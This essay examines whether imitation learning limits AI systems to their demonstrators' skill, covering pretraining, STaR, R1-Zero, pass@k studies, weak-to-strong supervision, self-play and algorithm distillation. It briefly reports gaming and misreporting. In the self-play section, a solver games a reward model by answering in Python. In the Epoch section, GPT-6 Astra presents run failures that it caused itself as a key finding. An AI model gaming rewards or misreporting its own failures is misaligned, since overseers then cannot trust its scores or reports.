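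Imitation doesn't always cap an agent at the skill of its demonstrators. The cap holds for a faithful copy that samples its actions, under the premises of the ceiling argument, but ChessFormer outplayed the people in its data without any reinforcement learning. Other agents started from weak demonstrators and outgrew them, so starting from human data doesn't impose a permanent cap either.

Skild's robot also had more human help than the phrase "single objective" suggests. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model first learned dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human reference. Only the later self-play stage used no demonstrations. The drills may have solved the cold-start problem, since two robots that can't stay upright or kick a ball will rarely score.

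The announcement includes videos but no match statistics or comparison with human players, so it doesn't establish that self-play took the robot beyond human ability at anything. Skild also hasn't published a run without the drills, which would show how much the human references contributed.

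## Language models: training past the human text they imitate

Skild's claim that human data caps a robot at human ability resembles an older claim about language models, which also start by imitating people. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, minimises the same logarithmic penalty as behaviour cloning, over trillions of tokens.

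Language models have had more demonstrations than any other imitation learner, but they still lack good ones for some tasks. Unsolved mathematical problems have no human proofs to imitate, and on many questions, bad answers on the internet outnumber good ones. Papers and textbooks also tend to leave out false starts, so a model trains on finished arguments with little record of how their authors found them.

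### Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued against the view that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. His main point was that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, and one line reads 8633, 89, 97. The author chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. The smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes below 93, so a model that guesses evenly among them gets a penalty of ln 24, or about 3.18, while a model that can factor gets none. Other text is also harder to predict than to write. Researchers writing up an experiment, for example, only have to report what happened, but a model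 has to predict it. A model can therefore keep lowering its penalty by predicting better, well beyond the level of the writers.

This is compatible with the ceiling argument. Whoever wrote the list knew the primes before writing down their product, though the text doesn't show this. The record therefore contains answers that nobody could have given from the product alone. A model that imitated the record perfectly would factor numbers better than any person without outscoring the record.

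Critics replied that a penalty can reward a skill without training ever producing it. Training will mostly use a network's limited capacity for patterns that are common and easy to learn, and large factorisations and people's random slips are neither common nor easy to learn.

Another objection is that a predictor still outputs what a person would write. If most people get a medical question wrong, a perfect predictor that samples its answers will usually get it wrong too, even if its network contains everything needed to work out the right answer. Yudkowsky accepts this point, and compares the model to an actress who can predict and act out someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

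His argument shows that human text doesn't put a fixed limit on what a network can learn, but not how to get the network to write better answers than people would have. To do that, engineers have mostly changed what the training rewards.

### Copying solutions that reach the right answer

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs questions with known answers but only a handful of worked solutions:

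1. Show the model the worked solutions, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there. Keep the successful attempts and delete the hint.
4. Train the original model to copy everything kept so far in this round, then start again with the new model.

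Without the third step, a question that the model does not answer correctly in any round would add nothing to its training data.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using everyday questions with five possible answers:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions in the prompt, no training | 36.6% |
| Training on the answers alone | 60.0% |
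| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |

A model about 30 times larger scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. On school mathematics problems, STaR scored only 10.7%, though this was nearly double the 5.8% from training on answers.

Checking only the answer lets some bad reasoning through. If a model can solve half the questions and guesses the rest from five options, a sixth of the solutions that pass will be lucky guesses.

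In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek went further with a model called R1-Zero. It took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. There is also a small reward for using the requested format. Each solution then gets a weight of

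(r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is its own reward. Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct solutions get a weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so this method has a cold-start problem too.

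V3-Base was good enough to avoid it. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | None | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
| R1-Zero, most common of 64 answers | Reinforcement learning | 86.7% |
| R1 | Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning and further stages | 79.8% |

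During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. But the solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a "cold-start" set of several thousand long solutions before reinforcement learning. Models, including R1-Zero, wrote most of this material, and people tidied it up. The set made early training more stable and the output more readable. The term "cold-start" is slightly misleading, since a model that already solves 15.6% of such problems can earn rewards without help.

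By the end of 2025 the strongest models were solving nearly every problem on newer editions of the exam. R1-Zero is still important as evidence that a model can learn to write long, self-correcting solutions without copying a set of example solutions. But it was pretrained on human text, which includes a great deal of mathematics and many examples of people correcting their own mistakes.

### Whether reinforcement adds ability

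If the pretrained model could already write such solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made them more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

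pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning changes the model's chance of solving each one:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the usual score but made B unsolvable. A model that fails B 98% of the time still has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

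Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 before reinforcement learning than after it. On another test, a trained model was nearly 30% ahead at k = 1 and was still overtaken. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

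The original models could have got some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. On one set of school problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the original model did so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. This suggests lucky guesses don't explain the result, though the AIME sample is tiny.

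In June 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues disputed this point. They had another language model judge the reasoning and counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even at large k.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia had replied a month earlier that other researchers stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. As with AlphaStar, training penalized the model for departing from a reference policy, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty did not permanently limit how far the model could move from the original. On some kinds of puzzle, the trained model solved problems that the original got wrong on every attempt the researchers gave it. But on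 some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, training reduced coverage, as Yue and colleagues had found.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting ability when the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

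A calculation shows why that could work. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 30% of the time. It solves a two-step problem in 9% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. It solves a twelve-step problem only about once in 1.9 million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.05% chance of solving the problem at least once. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, and the skill carries over to longer problems, it will solve the twelve-step problem in 54% of attempts.

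Whether the trained model in this example has gained an ability depends partly on how ability is defined. The original model could already do every step, but it would have needed too many attempts to complete the solution in practice. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would solve any problem if k were large enough. It is more useful to ask whether training lets a model find solutions that repeated sampling couldn't find with a reasonable amount of computation. Liu's puzzle results suggest that it can, while Yue's experiments show that short training on familiar kinds of problem often doesn't.

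### Weaker and stronger teachers

Reinforcement learning on checked answers needs someone or something that can check them. In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the only available supervisor is less capable than the model. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier, and measured

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

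where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. An extra training term that rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, it rarely recovered more than a fifth.

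A perfect copy of the weak teacher would score 60% in the example and recover nothing. The student does better because it already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, and the labels mostly tell it which task to do. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a version of this for numerical predictions. If the student picks the best fit to the teacher's labels from a convex set of predictors that contains the true answer, then

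student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the errors are average squared errors and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. With a teacher's error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student therefore improves on its teacher by as much as it fails to imitate it. This doesn't hold for a student flexible enough to fit the teacher's mistakes as well. Also in 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, which helps when people can answer only the easy ones reliably.

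Early attempts to improve language models by copying a stronger one were disappointing. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained their own copies, with up to 13 billion parameters, and paid people to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's. The raters judged about 70% of them to be as good or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, the copies hardly improved on the models they started from, except on the kinds of task the copied answers covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. Training on more answers of the same sort helped little, but starting from a stronger base model helped a lot.

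Later copies did better when the teacher's answers included its reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to problems, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead. Yue and colleagues also found that copying a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems it could not solve before, at any number of attempts they tested. Even so, DeepSeek's copy scored below R1's 79.8%. Copying R1 raised the smaller model's ceiling, but R1's own skill had to come from something other than a stronger teacher.

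### Self-play without human tasks

Training R1-Zero didn't require worked solutions, but it did require questions that people had written and answered. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, doesn't require these either. A single model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. A computer runs the program to check the answer.

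When the model proposes a task, its reward is 1 minus its average success rate at solving that task, or 0 if it never solves it. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a task it solves in one of eight attempts and 0 for a task it always solves. This keeps the tasks difficult but useful, much as adjusting the Warcraft opponent's income did. The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model, already specialised in programming, by about 10 points on programming and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although none of the training tasks came from mathematics problems.

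Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. Kuba, Gu and colleagues extended self-play to these requests in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). Their model alternates between two roles, a challenger that writes requests and a solver that answers them. A second network, the reward model, scores the answers. Training rewards the solver for high scores and the challenger for writing requests that lead to low ones.

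The requests became harder as training went on. After 500 rounds, one was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in student-led projects. After 1,500, another was for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Unlike Absolute Zero, this game gives the challenger an incentive to make impossible requests. Some runs ended in nonsense, and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python because that scored well. The researchers countered these problems by penalising departures from the original model and by having that model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale. Both roles earned points for a good rating, so the game was no longer purely competitive.

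On AlpacaEval, a set of requests to chatbots, the model trained by self-play gave a better answer than the original model 40.6% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a ready-made set of requests written mostly by an OpenAI model, did so 40.9% of the time. The original model would win a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third. So the requests that the model invented during self-play were about as useful for training as the ready-made ones, but neither kind improved the model very much.

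In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed human text from pretraining itself. They started two networks, a generator and a learner, with random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes. The learner is trained only to predict those bytes.

The hard part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator more when a new sequence would change the learner's parameters in a direction similar to their change over the second half of training so far. A sequence the learner has mastered would hardly change the parameters, and random bytes would change them in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward. If the most difficult sequences were rewarded most, the generator could produce random bytes, which no learner can predict.

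With this reward, the generator found programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Drawing programs at random from a fixed distribution would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner also got better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA that it had never seen. Its penalty on each followed a curve of the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more computation can't lower, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the penalty above the floor. The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, without any further training.

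Self-play worked better than training on sequences from hand-designed artificial grammars for images, music and speech, but worse for text and code. It seems to have taught the learner general patterns such as copying and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data. It can't teach the learner that Paris is the capital of France, because computation alone can't produce facts about a particular world. The researchers say their method doesn't replace natural data, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 25 million parameters.

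"Zero data" means something different in each of these projects, and none of them worked without any human input:

| Method | Starting point | Source of tasks | What scores the work | Remaining human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Model pretrained on human text | People | Known answers | Text, questions and answers |
| Absolute Zero | Model pretrained on human text | The model | Running a program | Text, task types and instructions |
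| Language Self-Play | Chat model | The model | A reward model and the original model's ratings | Text, earlier chat training, human preferences and hand-written prompts |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Random parameters | The generator | The learner's progress | Programming language, reward design, and natural data for choosing settings |

The last entry comes closest to learning from nothing. Cowsik and colleagues never trained on natural data, but they chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which worked best on web text and DNA. They also tried several rewards on small models before picking one.

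### David Silver's case for learning without human data

The best-known case for moving away from human data altogether is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that models have used up most of the high-quality human data, and that what remains can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. In their view, an agent should therefore learn mainly from acting in the world and observing what happens. Its rewards should come from measurable effects, such as a heart rate or an exam result, because a person who judges a plan in advance may reject a good idea without understanding it.

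Silver and Sutton also think that human ways of reasoning can hold a model back. A model trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get from spirits to mechanics, and imitating the older texts more accurately wouldn't have helped. In 2026 Silver left DeepMind and founded the company Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this approach.

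AlphaGo Zero supports part of the argument, but few real tasks are like Go, which has exact rules, a clear winner and games that a computer can play quickly. One of the essay's own examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, also started from human data. It was given about 100,000 human proofs before it generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. As with AlphaStar, the human examples made it possible to start earning rewards.

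Silver's argument is more convincing about where further improvement must come from than about discarding human text at the start. A model trained without human text would have to rediscover language as well as facts about the world, and a model that starts with it can move beyond imitation without losing what it learned by imitating.

### Open problems and ordinary research in late 2026

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of whether a model can get past its demonstrations, because nobody has written down the answer. By December 2026 models had passed this test many times. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. According to a passage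 of the analysis quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in 2026, and people working alone resolved seven.

The largest single release came from OpenAI on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, fully solving 63% of the 372 and settling special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs or disproofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many candidates.

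Leech and colleagues also estimate that each result took between one and twenty million tokens and cost roughly $100 to $1,000. That is far too few tokens for a blind search through possible proofs, so training must have made the right steps fairly likely. This doesn't settle the pass@k dispute, because OpenAI has not published what the same model could do before reinforcement learning.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He had borrowed it from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and used it in geometry. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. This looks like what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, which their own small model mostly failed to achieve. As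 Sauer points out, human mathematicians also reuse techniques, so the reuse doesn't show that the model was merely copying.

Models have done less well at ordinary research. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own staff's work, such as planning studies and designing charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in October the best two models met 65% of the standards an employee would have to meet. The models suggested promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

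A new round in November had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

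One likely reason for the difference is that a computer or an expert can tell whether a proof is correct, so a model can practise on many problems and learn from its successful attempts. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a research plan is worth carrying out, so for that judgement a model depends more heavily on human examples and ratings, and imitation limits it more. The two records also count success differently, since OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish the 372 that worked, while Epoch marked every attempt.

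A missing score can't be the whole explanation, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a better training method and received a clear numerical score for the improvement. Their results were compared with those of a method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain. Testing each idea required a training run, so the models could try far fewer ideas than when searching for a proof.

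## Copying a skill and copying how the skill was acquired

An imitator usually copies what its demonstrators did. It might also copy how they got better at it, and then keep improving after the recordings end.

In the earlier example, 50 Cornerstone volunteers each played 20 games and gained about 200 Elo points. Behaviour cloning mixes all their moves together and loses the order in which they learned. Suppose instead that a network predicts a volunteer's next move from everything that volunteer has played so far, including the results. It could then play its first game like a beginner and its 20th like someone with practice. It is less clear whether its 21st game would be better than its 20th, and its 500th better still.

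Five volunteers discovered the double threat halfway through their games. The network may have learned only that some players start making double threats around the tenth game. Or it may have learned how people make such discoveries, which would help it find tactics that no volunteer found. The recordings fit both possibilities equally well.

### Byrnes's argument

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that imitation can't teach a model how to keep learning. In a related exchange, he illustrated the claim with a thought experiment about chess. A program learns by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, but stops when it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A transformer learns to imitate the program's whole history, starting from its first random moves. The transformer is then frozen and made to continue the history. The question is whether it could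 reach 3500, as the original program might after millions more games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2500 would score about 0.3 points in 100 games against one rated 3500.

Byrnes is confident that it could not. His argument has five steps:

1. Self-play improves a program by changing its network's parameters. Each change builds on earlier ones, over millions of steps.
2. Once imitation training is over, the transformer's parameters stay fixed. Only its context (the record it can read) and its activations (the temporary numbers it computes from that record) still vary.
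3. To continue the history, the transformer would have to do with activations alone what the program did by changing its parameters.
4. An ideal learner that could test every possible computer program against the history would eventually hit on self-play training itself, and could run it forward. Real training only searches among the functions that a transformer can compute. Byrnes thinks that none of these will in practice reproduce a different large learning algorithm over millions of steps.
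5. An engineer could add code that really does change the parameters through self-play, but then the improvement would come from self-play and not from imitation.

Byrnes accepts that context can replace a few parameter updates, so a model might imitate what a person learns in a minute, but he doubts that it can imitate years of learning.

The third step can be challenged because the transformer could improve in some other way than by reproducing self-play training. The fifth step depends partly on what counts as imitation. One critic proposed using imitation to learn the update rule itself, which would then change the parameters while the agent acts. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if programmers had first written down a family of learning algorithms to choose from. But testing each candidate takes a lot of computation, so engineers normally use such searches only to adjust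 a few settings.

### Searching and taking notes in writing

Another critic described how a language model could carry out the search in Go by writing it down. It would write out a position with a value for each move, consider 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, evaluate the 196 resulting positions and revise the original values. At several hundred tokens per position, the search would fit in a leading model's 200,000-token context in 2025.

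This would be a form of expert iteration. Byrnes did not object to it, because in the proposal the model then trains on the revised values, which changes its parameters. Without that training, search still makes a player stronger, but the gain may come all at once. For example, a frozen copy of AlphaGo Zero would search no better after a thousand games than after one. A frozen model has to use its earlier conclusions to keep improving.

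It could do so by keeping notes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent reasoning steps it can take before it produces a token. Writing removes that limit because each new token goes back into the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run a million layers in sequence. However, only the token goes back, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

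Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a model's training text omits linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked to build on them. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and Byrnes argues that the model would have to work out all of these concepts afresh for every token. Its own notes would help it no more than extra textbook pages. A human student would manage because weeks of study change the student's brain.

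One critic accepted that the models of early 2026 would fail this test but did not accept that all future models must fail it. A good explanation can be much quicker to absorb than the material it explains, and reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. The model could also learn to detect that it hasn't understood something and generate another explanation.

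Models have since solved open problems, which shows that a model can make substantial progress by reasoning in writing. This is only indirect evidence, though, because the models' parameters already contained most of the mathematics they needed, and the test Byrnes proposes requires a field missing from the training text.

### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy improvement directly. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and saved each run from the first clumsy attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer to minimise

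−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where aₜ is the recorded action, oₜ is what the agent observes at that moment, and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards, from several attempts if there is room. This is the behaviour cloning penalty with a learning history in place of a single state. Finally, they froze the network and gave it new tasks.

In the Dark Room tasks, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It sees only its own coordinates, earns a point for each step it spends on the goal, and returns to the centre for the next attempt. In Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be on any of the 81 squares, so there are 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze is a similar search in a three-dimensional room, which the agent sees through a camera.

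The frozen network improved from one attempt to the next in all of these, and in Key-to-Door it nearly reached the best possible score on mostly unfamiliar tasks. This is *in-context reinforcement learning*, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as solving new tasks without updating any parameters, by conditioning on context such as past actions and observations. A network trained only on expert runs mostly failed to improve, because the experts in its data never had to look for the goal.

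The method needed a lot of data. When trained on histories from 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks, the network learned nothing on new ones, and it did best with 1,212 or more. The network also needed a context of two to four attempts to become nearly optimal.

The network learned in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied. Laskin and colleagues could speed it up by keeping only every tenth attempt from each history, which taught it to improve in bigger jumps. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) cautions that skipping too many attempts makes learning unstable. But faster learning isn't evidence of a higher final skill level. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may then need only two, by using the friend's strategy. In Laskin's experiments, the original algorithm's final performance was slightly better than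 the network's.

Critics also pointed out that Dark Room doesn't require a general way of learning. A network could wander until it finds the rewarded cell, then return to it in every later attempt.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator would do. Its probability for action a after history h is

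P(a|h) = Σ P(M|h) · P_source(a|h, M),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks M. The imitator infers which task it probably faces, then acts as the source algorithm would at that point. In Dark Room, one reward is enough to identify the task. This is the ceiling argument again, applied to learning histories, since a perfect copy improves exactly as its source does. The formula also holds only for histories that could have occurred in the data, so it doesn't determine what happens after the recordings end.

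To make the context last longer, Ma and colleagues built an agent that compresses older experience into a fixed-size memory and updates it as it goes. In one test, the agent chose among slot machines 50 times, went through a series of meaningless steps and then chose 50 more times. It had trained with 50 meaningless steps but still matched the source algorithm when tested with 200, while a standard version with a long context got much worse. In Key-to-Door, however, it scored below two methods that had received extra information, such as the optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the poor algorithm it had learned from.

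### Whether any imitator passed its source

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, report agents that clearly outperformed everything in their data. The "learning histories" were artificial. The researchers took a fixed policy and replaced its actions with random ones, always at first and then less and less often. In some experiments they stopped while there was still a lot of noise, so that even the best recorded play was mediocre:

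| Task | Best recorded play | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

In the first two tasks, the fixed policy had the goal's location and fell short only because of the random actions. The imitator could beat it by leaving out the noise, much as a clone at low temperature outplays an erratic demonstrator. It still had to find each new goal itself, but the data contained no process of discovery for it to extend. Its advantage also shrank as the data got worse. When the best recorded play in Key-to-Door reached only 15% of the maximum score, few recordings showed the door opening, and the imitator failed to learn the task.

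Other results leave the question open too. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data. But the method trains on the optimal action for each situation, so someone must already know those actions. Byrnes notes that none of the four learning curves he examined in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* shows the imitator outperforming its source.

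*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) adds a search over action sequences. The model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow various actions, extends the most promising sequences and takes the first action of the best one. This could produce better actions than the source algorithm would have chosen, though programmers wrote the planning procedure and the model did not learn it by imitation.

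The closest example of learning that continues past the imitated steps is a small, informal experiment. One of Byrnes's readers trained a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, to imitate the first 50 steps of an algorithm for choosing among slot machines. The reader reported that the network kept learning until step 100. The algorithm only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, so the network had to hold far less in memory than a new understanding of chess would require.

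### Language models that reread their own attempts

Ordinary language models don't train on learning histories of this kind, but engineers often show a model its earlier attempts and their scores, hoping it will improve. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores make any difference. In their main experiment, a model with nine billion parameters repeatedly tried the same programming problems and text-based science tasks. It did better when it could see its earlier attempts than when it started afresh. Leaving out the scores, or reversing them so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, hardly reduced the improvement.

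The model mostly copied what it saw. When it had only the problem, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten fixed earlier attempts, compared with 34.3% when it could also read those attempts without scores. The share fell to 30.5% when the attempts came with their true scores, and to about 27% when every attempt was marked as a failure. In a further test of six models, correct scores clearly helped in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

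This is evidence against the idea that a model will learn by trial and error simply because its trials are in the context. It is weaker evidence against learning from written notes. Copying fell to about 12% when a written summary of what had gone wrong replaced the attempts, but Kwon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to such summaries. They also didn't test any model with more than 100 billion parameters.

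### An experiment that could decide it

The two sides disagree about whether new understanding can be stored in the context or requires changing the parameters. Byrnes has suggested testing this by cutting off the training data well before the source algorithm has finished learning. None of the experiments above did this with a real learning process and then showed the imitator continuing to improve as the source would have.

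An engineer could test this in Cornerstone by saving many self-play runs, deleting everything after the programs reach a middling level, and training a transformer on the rest. The frozen transformer could then play thousands of games, with a simulator and unlimited notes. One of Byrnes's critics expects a future imitator to pass the chess version of this test but thinks it might need about as many games as AlphaZero played.

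Two comparisons would rule out simpler explanations. Running the last recorded policy at low temperature would show whether the transformer beats it only by removing noise. Running the transformer with its notes erased but the same amount of search would separate what it had learned from what it could work out on the spot. If the transformer with its notes kept getting stronger and clearly outperformed both, Byrnes would be wrong about this game. A small gain that soon levelled off would be weak evidence either way, since he already allows for a few updates' worth of learning in context.

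Success in Cornerstone might not carry over to a science, where new ideas depend more heavily on one another. The linear algebra test would address that directly, but it requires training a large language model from scratch on text with every trace of linear algebra removed.
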